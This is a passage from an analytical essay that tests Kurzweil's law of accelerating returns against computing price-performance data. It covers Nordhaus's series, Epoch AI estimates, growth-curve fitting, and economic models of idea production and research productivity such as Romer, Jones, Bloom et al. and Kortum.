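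Extrapolating the curve is risky because a modest error in the middle of the record has a large effect later. Replacing the constants 6.00, 20.40 and 11.00 with 15, 29.4 and 20 leaves the values for 1900 and 2000 unchanged and raises the value for 1950 from 1.2 calculations per second to 10. But it lowers the value for 2023 from 10¹⁶ to about 2 × 10¹⁴, a fiftyfold difference.

### The forecast for 2023

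Kurzweil's curve reaches 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 around 2023. He considered that speed enough to reproduce the functions of a human brain. The curve reaches the same speed for one cent around 2037.

To check the forecast, we have to decide what counts as a calculation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts operations on 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven decimal places. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that do many calculations in parallel, and newer ones often work faster with less precise numbers. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number, and calls the result bit-operations.

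Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip, cost about $30,000 in 2023. It can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so $1,000 bought about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, roughly 300 times fewer than Kurzweil predicted. Counting 8-bit operations instead would halve that ratio. Even if every bit-operation counted as a separate calculation, the average $1,000 spent on AI chips in early 2023 bought only 5.6 × 10¹⁴ per second, 18 times fewer than he predicted.

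Google's TPU v6e does better, with about 2 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second for $1,000. But that figure is based on what Google paid its manufacturing partners, not a market price, and the chip appeared a year after the forecast date.

Adjusting for inflation since 2000 would raise these figures, but by less than a factor of two. Other choices favour the forecast. Epoch AI uses peak speeds, which real programs often don't reach, and the price of the chip without the rest of the computer.

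Measured in 16-bit operations, the hardware of early 2023 matched the level that Kurzweil's curve gives for 2015. By the end of 2025, the average AI chip had reached at best the curve's level for mid-2016. The shortfall relative to the curve had grown from about 300-fold to more than 1,000-fold.

Kurzweil's own update shows a smaller shortfall. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he says that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation, or one doubling every 1.3 years. The fitted double exponential implies about a 220,000-fold increase between 2005 and 2023, or one doubling a year. The increase he reports is close to what a steady exponential would give.

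Some error is normal in an 18-year forecast. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found that the logarithm of the error grows roughly with the square of the time ahead. But this error comes from the claim that doubling times keep falling, which is what distinguishes Kurzweil's law from Moore's.

### Two centuries of data

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from manual arithmetic and the abacus to personal computers. His unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He measured early machines mostly by the time they took to add, and later ones by benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks such as compiling a program or modelling the weather.

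To calculate costs, Nordhaus spread the price of each machine over its working life, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, and added operating costs. He then fitted connected straight lines to the logarithm of the cost, allowing the slope to change every ten years from 1945. The table shows his slopes as doubling times for the computing that a dollar buys, alongside the average doubling times on Kurzweil's curve.

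| Period | Nordhaus, years per doubling | Kurzweil's curve, years per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–65 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–75 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–85 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–95 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Both columns imply about 40 doublings in 61 years. On Kurzweil's curve the doubling time falls steadily, but in Nordhaus's data it rises for four decades, drops sharply after 1985, and then rises slightly. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s.

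The largest change came around the Second World War. Nordhaus found no statistically clear fall in the cost of computing before 1945, whereas Kurzweil's curve shows computing power per dollar doubling every three years in that period. A statistical test put the break at 1944, although neighbouring years fitted almost as well. If Nordhaus is right, most of the long-run acceleration came in one jump, when electronic computers replaced calculators.

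The early data are poor. Nordhaus considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of 32 technologies from before 1940. He estimated that the best machines before the war were 10 to 100 times as fast as manual calculation, while Moravec's figure for 1940 was a thousand times. These early points strongly affect a fitted double exponential because they help determine how sharply it bends.

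Nordhaus (2015) extended the series to 2012 in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* and found that the cost of a standard computation had fallen by an average of 53 percent a year since 1940. He thought the speed of individual chips might have grown more slowly over the previous decade, but that parallel computing and better software had made up for this in many applications.

### Have doubling times kept shrinking?

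Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's work to 2022. For central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in computers, they matched benchmark scores to prices and allowed the trend to change in 2005 and 2015. For GPUs, they used prices and 32-bit speeds from 2006 onwards. They give rates in base-10 logarithms, which look misleadingly small when written as percentages, so the table converts them into doubling times.

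| Period | CPUs, years per doubling | GPUs, years per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–05 | 1.5 | – |
| 2005–15 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| 2015–22 | 21 | 3.7 |

Doubling times became longer for both types of chip. The 21-year figure exaggerates the slowdown because it averages four benchmarks, including one on which computing became more expensive. On the benchmark that improved fastest, which measures how many whole-number tasks a machine completes in a given time, the doubling time was 5.9 years. The slowdown happened partly because, after about 2004, engineers could no longer put more transistors on a chip without using more power, so they could not keep raising the speed of each processor core.

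AI chips have improved faster since then. From 2023 to 2025, the performance that the average dollar bought rose by 49 percent a year, according to Epoch AI, doubling every 1.7 years (90 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 2.3 years). An earlier Epoch AI study found doubling times of 2.46 years for GPUs in general and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. The newer estimate is shorter, but its interval includes 2.07, and the two studies measure performance differently.

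A comparison over a longer period shows no shortening of the doubling time. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which is also one doubling every 1.7 years. Kurzweil's curve implies an increase of more than 700-fold over the same nine years.

Kurzweil fitted his double-exponential curve to the price-performance of computing hardware, but the data since 2000 don't follow it. His curve gives a doubling time of 1.7 years for 1972. The shortest doubling time in any of these studies is still Nordhaus's 0.9 years for 1985–95, even though many more people now work on improving chips. This does not show that progress in AI has slowed, since price-performance leaves out better algorithms and higher spending.

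### Which curve fits best?

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) made the most direct comparison of growth laws, before most of these newer data existed. It analysed six measures of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, three of raw performance and three of performance per dollar. Five of the six series began in the nineteenth century, and each included only record-breaking machines.

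The study compared four curves: an exponential, a hyperbola, two exponentials joined at whatever date fitted best, and a double exponential of the same form as Kurzweil's.

Nagy and colleagues also allowed for correlation between neighbouring points, which tend to lie on the same side of the trend, because treating them as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

They could reject the single exponential for all six measures. They compared the other three curves using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The joined exponentials beat the hyperbola on five of the six measures, and the double exponential did worse than the hyperbola on four, but the differences were too small to rank the curves with any confidence. The margins of error were also too wide to usefully date the singularities in the hyperbolic fits.

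The three curves nearly coincide over the period the data cover and diverge widely afterwards. The study is therefore good evidence that information technology improved faster in the late twentieth century than in the nineteenth, which Nordhaus's data also show. It is weak evidence for a double exponential, because a single permanent change in the rate of improvement fits the data about as well.

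Nagy and colleagues did not treat the fitted break as a technological revolution. They expected the joined exponentials to forecast badly, because a model that allows one break gives no reason to rule out another. The slowdown that Coyle and Hampton found looks like such a break.

### How splicing and endpoints create acceleration

A long record has to join different technologies, and this can produce falling doubling times even when no technology's rate of improvement increases. Suppose one kind of machine doubles in performance every five years. A rival starts a thousand times worse but doubles every two years, and overtakes it after 33 years. A list of record-breaking machines will show the doubling time falling from five years to two. Someone who fits a double exponential to the list will predict that the doubling time will keep falling, although both technologies have improved at constant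 rates.

This bias is always toward acceleration. A technology that starts behind can take the lead only by improving faster than the leader, so as long as all the technologies grow exponentially, each such change of leader shortens the doubling time. The acceleration in the record is real, but it need not come from feedback, and it continues only if another technology that improves even faster takes the lead.

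Changes in what counts as a calculation have a similar effect. If performance doubles every two years for a decade, it rises 32-fold. If the series also switches from 32-bit to 8-bit operations, and this makes the chip four times as fast, the measured increase is 128-fold and the doubling time appears to be 1.4 years.

Nordhaus tested his series for this kind of distortion by having a personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. On those operations alone, the computer was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as manual calculation. His chain of benchmarks gave 4.1 × 10¹¹, so joining the benchmarks had introduced little error, at least for simple arithmetic.

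The doubling time also depends on the weight given to each technology. Coyle and Hampton combined CPUs and GPUs into a single index. Assuming GPUs made up 1 percent of use in 2006, the doubling time for 2015–22 is 3.6 years if that share grew by 30 percent a year and 16 years if it grew by 10 percent a year.

People can also choose which measure to follow. Muehlhauser and Rieber report in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004 and that growth in memory per dollar slowed. Computations per dollar kept growing exponentially because manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip. Kurzweil has good reason to prefer that measure because buyers care what they get for their money, but the trend would have looked very different to someone whose program could run on only one core.

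The choice of starting and ending dates can reverse the conclusion about whether growth is accelerating. In Nordhaus's data, the doubling time falls from 3.2 years in 1975–85 to 0.9 years in 1985–95. If the record starts in 1985 and continues to 2022 with the CPU data, the doubling time lengthens. Kurzweil's twentieth-century record ended soon after the fastest decade, 1985–95.

Even three years of data can mislead about the trend. Epoch AI found that the performance of AI chips per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. That drop in doubling time, from 12 years to one, mostly reflects when a new product came out.

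Nagy and colleagues used the data to determine where the break falls, which removes some of the freedom to choose segments. They quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments".

### How much data it takes to detect acceleration

Even without these problems, random variation would make acceleration hard to see. Li and colleagues give a general formula for the number of improvements that their ideal observer, who knows the starting rate and the possible acceleration, needs to see. It depends on ℓ, the amount by which each improvement would raise the natural logarithm of the rate of arrival if growth were accelerating. For small ℓ and a 5 percent risk of error, the number is about

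n = 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

After k improvements, the logarithm of the rate is kℓ higher than it would be without acceleration, and the next waiting time provides evidence roughly proportional to (kℓ)². Summed over n improvements, this evidence grows as ℓ²n³. The total must reach a fixed size for a given risk of error, so the number of improvements needed is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). If the acceleration per improvement is eight times weaker, the observer needs four times as many improvements.

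Suppose each improvement raises W by 10 percent and the rate of arrival is proportional to W^0.39, as in the earlier example of a singularity after about 17 months. Then ℓ is 0.39 × ln 1.1, or 0.037, and the formula gives 29 improvements, while the exact number is 30. Those 30 improvements take 11.4 months on average, by which time improvements arrive three times as fast as at the start. The expected time left before the singularity is then 5.6 months.

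The same formula gives a rough illustration for Kurzweil's curve if each doubling is treated as one random improvement. The curve doubles 48 times between 1900 and 2000, while its growth rate rises 3.4-fold. ℓ therefore averages about 0.026, and the observer would need 37 doublings, or most of the century.

Real observers who don't know the starting rate must estimate it from the same data. Li and colleagues calculate, but have not proved, that this requires about 1.6 times as many improvements. For Kurzweil's curve that would be 58, more than there were in the century. Actual progress is probably smoother than one random event per doubling, which makes a changing rate easier to detect and helps to explain why Nagy and colleagues could reject a constant one.

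If ℓ is also unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed amount of data is enough, because the data can't distinguish a sufficiently weak acceleration from steady growth. The formula also assumes that any acceleration began with the first observation and that the observer runs the test only once. Someone who repeats the test after every new chip will eventually get a false alarm unless they use a stricter standard.

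Researchers also have to infer improvements from prices and benchmark scores, which contain errors and cover only the machines that people happened to record. The test can only distinguish accelerating growth from steady growth. Telling a double exponential from a hyperbola requires measuring how the acceleration itself changes, which takes far more data unless the hyperbola is already close to its singularity.

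## Idea production with diminishing returns

Data on computing prices cover only the results of research. A better test of Kurzweil's equation compares those results with the amount of research that produced them. Economists began making such comparisons in the 1990s because an influential model of economic growth included the same assumption as Kurzweil's.

### Romer's equation

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model in which companies do research for profit. Each new idea is a design for a new kind of machine or other capital good. A company can stop its rivals from selling its design but not from learning from it, and any number of people can use the same idea at once. All existing knowledge therefore helps every researcher, and Romer wrote

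dW/dt = δNW

Here N is the number of researchers, weighted by their skills. The growth rate of knowledge is δN, so each researcher raises knowledge by a fixed percentage a year, however much people already know. If a million researchers make knowledge grow by 2 percent a year, two million will make it grow by 4 percent. The economy grows at the same rate as knowledge because each new design adds as much to production as the last.

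Romer got steady exponential growth by holding the number of researchers constant. If it grows exponentially instead, the result is Kurzweil's double exponential.

Romer recognised that unlimited growth depended on the power of W being 1. With a lower power, companies would gradually move people from research to production, and growth would slow. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) notes that Romer saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking.

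### Jones's generalisation

In 1995 Charles Jones let both powers vary, which gives the general equation dW/dt = δN^λW^φ. Romer's equation is the case λ = φ = 1.

The effort exponent, λ, accounts for duplicated work among people researching at the same time. The knowledge exponent, φ, determines how a researcher's output changes as knowledge accumulates. If knowledge has grown a hundredfold, a researcher adds 100 times as much knowledge in a year as a predecessor did if φ = 1, ten times as much if φ = 0.5, the same amount if φ = 0, and a hundredth as much if φ = −1. The *percentage* gain per researcher stays constant only if φ = 1. Economists use "diminishing returns to knowledge" for any φ below 1, including cases where researchers have become far more productive in absolute terms.

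The equation adds all research into a single total, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Estimates of λ and φ therefore apply to roughly the mix of researchers that produced the data.

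### Three results of growing research

Suppose research input N grows exponentially at a rate g, and let G stand for the growth rate of knowledge. Dividing Jones's equation by W gives

G = δN^λW^(φ−1)

The growth of N raises G at the rate λg. If φ is below 1, the growth of W lowers G at the rate (1 − φ)G. Together,

dG/dt = G[λg − (1 − φ)G]

For φ below 1, this is the logistic equation, with the growth rate in place of the quantity itself. The growth rate follows an S-curve and settles where the bracket is zero, at

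G = λg/(1 − φ)

Knowledge never levels off and eventually grows exponentially, at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of research. With λ = 1 and research growing at 3 percent a year, that rate is 6 percent a year if φ is 0.5 and 30 percent if φ is 0.9.

If φ = 1, the second term in the bracket disappears, so G grows exponentially forever and knowledge grows double-exponentially. If φ is above 1, the second term is positive, so a higher G raises G's own growth rate, and knowledge becomes infinite in finite time. The table shows the growth rate of knowledge when it starts at 2 percent a year, with λ = 1 and g = 3 percent.

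| φ | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 200 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 2.9% | 3.0% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 4.1% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 7.3% | 18% | 29% | 30% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 40% | 807% | rises without limit |
| 1.1 | 12% | – | – | infinite in year 92 |

Kurzweil's model with growing spending is the fourth row. If φ stays even slightly below 1, the model's double exponential becomes an ordinary exponential, although the change may take a long time to appear. With φ = 0.99, knowledge is growing 36 percent a year in year 100, against 40 percent in the double-exponential case. Its growth rate eventually settles at 300 percent a year but doesn't reach half that until year 167.

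Duplicated work does not have this effect. With φ = 1 and λ = ½, the growth rate of knowledge still rises exponentially, at half the pace.

The value of φ also determines the effect of a one-time increase in research. In Romer's model, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate of knowledge. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the same doubling raises the growth rate only temporarily. Growth eventually returns to 6 percent, with knowledge four times as large as it would otherwise have been. If research input stops growing, the growth rate of knowledge falls towards zero, dropping from 6 percent to 3 percent in the first 33 years.

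Kurzweil's figures for information technology give a rough value of φ. Spending rose 1,700-fold over 45 years, or nearly 11 doublings, while the growth rate of computing power doubled only once. Nearly ten doublings of spending therefore went into offsetting diminishing returns. If the doubling time of computing power fell smoothly from two years to one, computing power doubled about 32 times over the same period. Each time it doubled, spending had to rise by about 0.3 of a doubling to keep the growth rate from falling. With λ = 1, this makes φ about 0.7. The estimate treats all spending on information technology as research, as Kurzweil's model does.

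### Jones's evidence

If φ = 1, growth should speed up as more people do research. Jones observed that research employment in the United States had risen several-fold, in absolute numbers and as a share of the workforce, while productivity growth had not risen. He concluded that φ must be below 1.

Newer data show the same pattern. Fort and colleagues find that the real research spending of US companies has tripled since 1977, while growth in their sales per worker has stayed roughly flat. If λ = φ = 1, tripling research should have raised a growth rate of 2 percent to 6 percent. Duplicated work can't explain the difference unless it is extreme, because even with λ = ½ the rate would have risen to about 3.5 percent.

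φ could still equal 1 if, as the economists Peter Howitt and Pietro Peretto suggested, a growing economy spreads its researchers over more and more products. If the number of products rises as fast as the number of researchers, the number of researchers per product stays constant, and each product improves at the same rate as before. Romer's equation could then be right for every product, even though total research rises and the economy's growth rate does not. Testing this requires data on particular products.

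### Research productivity, product by product

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) collected data on research productivity, which they defined as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. In Romer's equation, this ratio is the constant δ. If φ is below 1, the ratio falls as the technology improves.

Research also needs equipment, so a count of scientists would leave out part of the input. Bui (2025), in slides also titled *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, explains that Bloom and colleagues instead divided total research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the budget could have hired. This keeps salary increases from being counted as additional research.

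Their best-known case is Moore's law. They treated transistor density as growing at a constant 35 percent a year, doubling every two years. To measure research input, they added up the research spending of chip companies and makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, including defunct ones such as Fairchild. By 2014, maintaining that growth rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Research productivity had fallen by 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years.

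The size of the fall depends on what counts as chip research. It is eightfold under a narrow definition and 26-fold under a broad one. If the output is the overall productivity of the semiconductor industry instead of transistor density, the fall ranges from fivefold to 13-fold.

For crops, the output was the growth rate of yield per acre between 1969 and 2009. For medicine, it was the years of life saved by lower death rates from a disease. The number of scientific publications or clinical trials stood in for medical research effort. The table shows some of the results.

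| Field and measure of research | Rise in research | Change in research productivity | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 18-fold | fell 18-fold | −6.8% |
| Corn, research on seeds | 23-fold | fell 52-fold | −9.9% |
| Corn, including crop protection | 5.3-fold | fell 12-fold | −6.2% |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold | +1.3% |
| Cancer, all publications | 3.5-fold | fell 1.2-fold | −0.6% |
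| Heart disease, all publications | 5.1-fold | fell 5.3-fold | −3.7% |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 24-fold | fell 25-fold | −7.2% |
| 469 listed companies, sales over three decades | 3.8-fold | fell 9.2-fold | −11.1% |

Research productivity falls in almost all the entries, which is evidence against Romer's equation holding within each product. But the size of the fall depends heavily on how research is measured. For cancer, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s before declining.

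The medical results are a stricter test than the others because their output is an amount, years of life saved, rather than a percentage. Research productivity would have stayed constant on this measure if each study had kept saving the same number of years. The declines suggest that studies save fewer years than they used to, although some of the drop may come from researchers publishing more papers for the same amount of work.

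### How close chips come to φ = 1

W grows at a constant rate only if growth in research exactly offsets the fall in research productivity. With λ = 1, 1 − φ then equals the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the growth rate of W. For chips, this is 6.8 percent divided by 35 percent, or about 0.2, so φ is about 0.8. The narrow definition of chip research gives a φ of 0.86, and Intel's research alone gives 0.61.

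For the US economy as a whole, research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year while productivity grew by 1.5 percent. These rates imply that 1 − φ is about 3.4, so φ is about −2.4. Chip research has lost productivity faster than research in general, even though its returns diminish much more slowly. As Bui summarises the explanation, slowly diminishing returns made it worthwhile to expand chip research especially fast.

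Even a drop in φ from 1 to 0.8 turns accelerating growth into steady growth. With λ = φ = 1, an 18-fold rise in research would have cut the doubling time of transistor density from two years to about six weeks. If φ is 0.8 instead, and research input grows at 6.8 percent a year, density grows steadily at about 35 percent a year, the rate of Moore's law.

How far φ is from 1 also depends on how one measures a chip. Transistors per square millimetre grew at 35 percent a year, so transistors per millimetre of length, which is the square root, grew at 17.5 percent. On that measure φ is 0.61. Changing the measure in this way can move φ closer to 1 or further away, but not from one side of 1 to the other.

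The estimates also assume λ = 1. If λ were ½, the same data would put φ for chips at 0.9. For a given measure of W, the data determine only the ratio r = λ/(1 − φ), which is about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the whole economy. In the long run, each additional percentage point of growth in research adds r percentage points to the growth rate of W.

### Objections to the measurements

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early draft of Bloom and colleagues' paper, questions the choice of exponential growth as the standard. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. The comment argues that it should be no surprise if the next doubling, from 32 million to 64 million times the original density, takes 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling did. In absolute terms, each researcher now adds over a million times as much density.

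This is a fair complaint about the phrase "harder to find", but it does not help Romer or Kurzweil. Their equation requires a constant *percentage* gain per researcher, so that is the right standard for testing it. The complaint implies that φ is above 0 and below 1.

Errors in measuring output are also unlikely to reconcile φ = 1 with the data. Bloom and colleagues reply that research input typically doubles every 10 to 15 years, so for φ = 1 to hold, true growth rates would have to double just as often. A technology that improved by 2 percent a year would have to improve by about 30 percent a year half a century later. Understating growth by a constant one percentage point a year would barely change the trend.

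Research input is harder to measure because companies learn from universities and from one another, and this learning doesn't appear in any budget. Bloom and colleagues treat such unmeasured help as part of research productivity, so it would exaggerate the decline only if it grew more slowly than measured research. The quality of researchers may also have changed. Fort and colleagues mention work by Ekerdt and Wu in which average research productivity falls because the additional people who choose research over production are less suited to it. That decline would be temporary, unlike the effect of a φ below 1.

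The choice of cases could also bias the results. Chips, corn and heart disease are established fields, and Bui suggests that research productivity may be rising in newer ones, such as gene editing. Bloom and colleagues' data on companies are broader. According to the blog Nintil, the economists Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method to companies in Germany and China in 2020 and found the same decline in research productivity. But companies that survive for decades are not typical either, and data on a much wider range of firms provide the most detailed challenge to the results.

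### Are ideas or growth getting harder to find?

Fort and colleagues object that Bloom and colleagues observe only growth and assume that it equals the growth of ideas, so anything else that holds growth back looks like a shortage of ideas. Because Bloom and colleagues can choose a different φ for each industry and period, their equation can always fit the data.

Fort and colleagues therefore studied the step from research to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth. They linked patents to census records for US companies from 1977 to 2021, including the many companies not listed on the stock market. Listed companies' share of domestic patents fell from 63 percent to 55 percent over that period.

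The number of patents per dollar of research fell among listed companies, as economists in the 1990s had found, but rose across all the companies. Doubling a company's research spending was associated with about 20 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 39 percent more by the 2010s.

The link from patents to growth did not weaken either. Between 1977 and 1982, when a company's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–17, the difference was 3.7 points. The part of growth that companies' own patents do not explain declined from the 1990s on. Fort and colleagues suspect that companies now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because the owners of ideas have become better at keeping rivals from using them.

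These findings are hard to reconcile with φ = −2.4 as a description of how people discover ideas, because with such a strongly negative φ, ideas per researcher should have fallen steeply. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since companies keep many inventions secret and some patents are nearly worthless. But patents per research dollar also rose when Fort and colleagues weighted them by citations from other companies or counted only breakthroughs, meaning patents that differ from earlier ones and resemble later ones.

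The findings do not, however, support φ = 1. If each patent is one unit of knowledge, patents per research dollar measure how much new knowledge each dollar produces, which rises whenever φ is above 0 and duplicated work does not cancel the gain. For φ to be 1, patents per dollar would have to rise as fast as the stock of patents. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that the stock's growth rate need not rise even if the number of new patents grows each year. They find that this rate has risen over the past century, with large swings, but it can also rise for a long time when φ is below 1, as in the table above.

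The company-by-company responses also don't measure φ. All companies draw on the same stock of knowledge, so its effect appears in the number of patents the average company obtains after adjusting for its research. If φ were 1, this average should have risen in proportion to knowledge, unless something else held it down. Fort and colleagues estimated the average in 18 ways. It fell clearly in only two and was flat, rising or mixed in most of the others, which is much less growth than Romer's equation predicts.

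Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, offer another explanation for slow growth. They find that the returns to companies' research in US manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. They conclude that research must also go out of date faster, and they find evidence of growing technological rivalry. If knowledge becomes obsolete at a rate d, Romer's equation gives a growth rate of δN − d. With a constant d, growth would still accelerate as N rises, but a d that rises with N could prevent this, even if φ is 1 for new discoveries.

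An essay in the magazine Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell, not harder to find. If any of these explanations is right, better policy might restore the lost growth, whereas it would not remove diminishing returns to knowledge. These explanations also make it risky to extrapolate φ = −2.4 far into the future. But whatever the explanation, growth did not speed up when research input tripled, and Kurzweil's equation predicts that it should have. The estimate for chips, his own subject, does not depend on patents or on the link between ideas and sales.

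### When knowledge raises the research input

So far, N has grown independently of W. But knowledge W can increase the research input N, for example by making it possible to feed a larger population or by improving AI systems that do research. As noted earlier, the exponents λ and φ add when N is proportional to W. The same reasoning applies when N responds more weakly or more strongly to W.

Suppose N = CW^θ. The exponent θ (theta) measures how strongly research input responds to knowledge. If θ = 1, doubling knowledge doubles the research input; if θ = ½, it raises it by 41 percent. C stands for everything else that affects the research input, such as budgets. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

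dW/dt = δC^λW^(φ+λθ)

With C constant, knowledge becomes infinite in finite time if φ + λθ is above 1. For instance, if φ = 0.5 and λ = θ = 1, the sum is 1.5. Knowledge that starts out growing at 5 percent a year becomes infinite after 40 years, even though every researcher faces diminishing returns throughout.

When φ is below 1, the condition φ + λθ > 1 is the same as θr > 1. Tadepalli explains such conditions intuitively. Ignoring duplicated work, doubling all the research ever done eventually doubles knowledge r times, which doubles the yearly research input θr times. If θr is above 1, the yearly input more than doubles, so the next doubling of total research takes less time than the last, whereas if θr is below 1, it takes longer.

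With r = 5, as for chips, the threshold is θ = 0.2, so research input would have to rise about 15 percent each time W doubles. With r = 0.3, as Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for the whole economy, it would have to rise roughly tenfold. At φ = 1, as in Kurzweil's model, the threshold is zero.

If C also grows, at a rate c, the three earlier results hold with φ + λθ in place of φ. For example, with φ = 0.5, λ = 1 and c = 3 percent, knowledge eventually grows at 6 percent a year without feedback, 12 percent with θ = 0.25, and 30 percent with θ = 0.4. At exactly θ = 0.5, growth is double-exponential, and above that there is a singularity. Kurzweil's curve can therefore arise even with strongly diminishing returns, but only if the feedback exactly offsets them.

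The history of chips cannot show how strong this feedback is. Research on chips grew at 6.8 percent a year while density grew at 35 percent. If companies expanded their research for reasons unrelated to better chips, these figures imply that φ is about 0.8 and that growth tends towards a steady rate. If better chips caused the whole expansion by creating new markets that paid for more research, then θ is 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2. The combined power, φ + θ, is then 1, and growth is exponential only because the feedback happens to balance the diminishing returns. A slightly stronger response, with θ = 0.25, would have produced a singularity 57 years after the start.

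## Why search makes ideas harder to find

In Jones's equation, the exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't explain why. One explanation treats research as search. Researchers try techniques whose quality they can't know in advance, and a new technique matters only if it beats the best one in use. As the best one improves, it becomes harder to beat, even if there are always more techniques to try.

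### How the best of many draws improves

In the simplest version, each attempt is an independent draw from a fixed distribution of quality. Knowledge, W, is the quality of the best draw so far. After n draws, the next one has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being a new best, because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. This is 9 percent after 10 draws and 0.001 percent after 100,000. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) compares this with temperature records: in a stable climate, record days become rarer the longer people keep records.

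This is true of any continuous distribution. How much each new best improves on the last depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how quickly the chance of beating a high standard falls as the standard rises.

- With a **Pareto** tail, the chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−β). If β = 2, one draw in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. A new best is on average twice as good as the old one, however good the old one was.
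- With an **exponential** tail, the chance is e^(−x), so about one draw in 22,000 exceeds 10. A new best is on average 1 unit better than the old one.
- With a **bounded** distribution, such as one spread evenly between 0 and 1, a new best on average closes half the remaining gap to the maximum.

| Draws, n | New bests so far | Pareto, β = 2 | Exponential | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 0.91 |
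| 1,000 | 7.5 | 56 | 7.5 | 0.999 |
| 100,000 | 12.1 | 560 | 12.1 | 0.99999 |

The last three columns show the expected quality of the best draw. It grows as n^(1/β) with the Pareto tail and as ln n with the exponential tail. Going from 1,000 draws to 100,000 makes the best technique ten times as good in the Pareto case, 1.6 times as good in the exponential case, and only 0.1 percent better in the bounded case.

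### What search implies for φ

Suppose that each unit of research input yields one draw a year, so dn/dt = N. With a Pareto tail, and leaving out constant factors, W = n^(1/β). Differentiating this and replacing n with W^β gives

dW/dt = (1/β) N W^(1−β)

This is Jones's equation with λ = 1 and φ = 1 − β. Since β is positive, φ is below 1, so diminishing returns follow from the search itself. With β = 2, φ is −1, so once techniques are ten times as good, a researcher adds a tenth as much in a year.

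With an exponential tail, W is roughly ln n, which gives

dW/dt = N e^(−W)

Each further unit of quality takes about 2.7 times as many draws as the one before. No constant φ describes this pattern, because the returns keep getting worse as W rises. The pattern may also provide a basis for Kurzweil's chess argument, although here the logarithm applies to all the searching ever done, not to each year's computation.

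### Kortum's steady growth

Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, described technological change as a search of this kind. Samuel Kortum (1994, revised 1997), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, used their model to explain a puzzle in the American data. From the late 1950s on, companies employed many more scientists and engineers and productivity kept rising, but the number of patents US inventors obtained each year showed little trend. Kortum proposed that inventions were becoming harder to find, but that each one still raised productivity by a similar percentage.

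In his model, researchers draw ideas for many different products, and an idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. If research input grows at a constant rate g, the total number of draws also grows at rate g in the long run, so each year's draws are a fraction g of all the draws ever made. For a product with n past draws, researchers make gn new ones in a year, and each has about a 1/n chance of being the new best. The product therefore gets g patents a year on average, however large n becomes.

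With a Pareto tail, each patent raises ln W by 1/β on average, so W grows at rate g/β. For example, if research grows by 4 percent a year and β is 2, each product gets a new best every 25 years on average, and productivity grows by 2 percent a year. With a million products, there would be 40,000 patents a year, and the number of researchers needed for each one would double every 17 years.

Kortum showed that steady growth from a constant flow of patents requires a Pareto tail. With an exponential tail, the same research would add a fixed *amount* to W each year. If W were 12.1, as in the table after 100,000 draws, it would gain 0.04 a year, or 0.3 percent, and this percentage would fall as W grew. With a bounded distribution, growth would stop no matter how fast research expanded.

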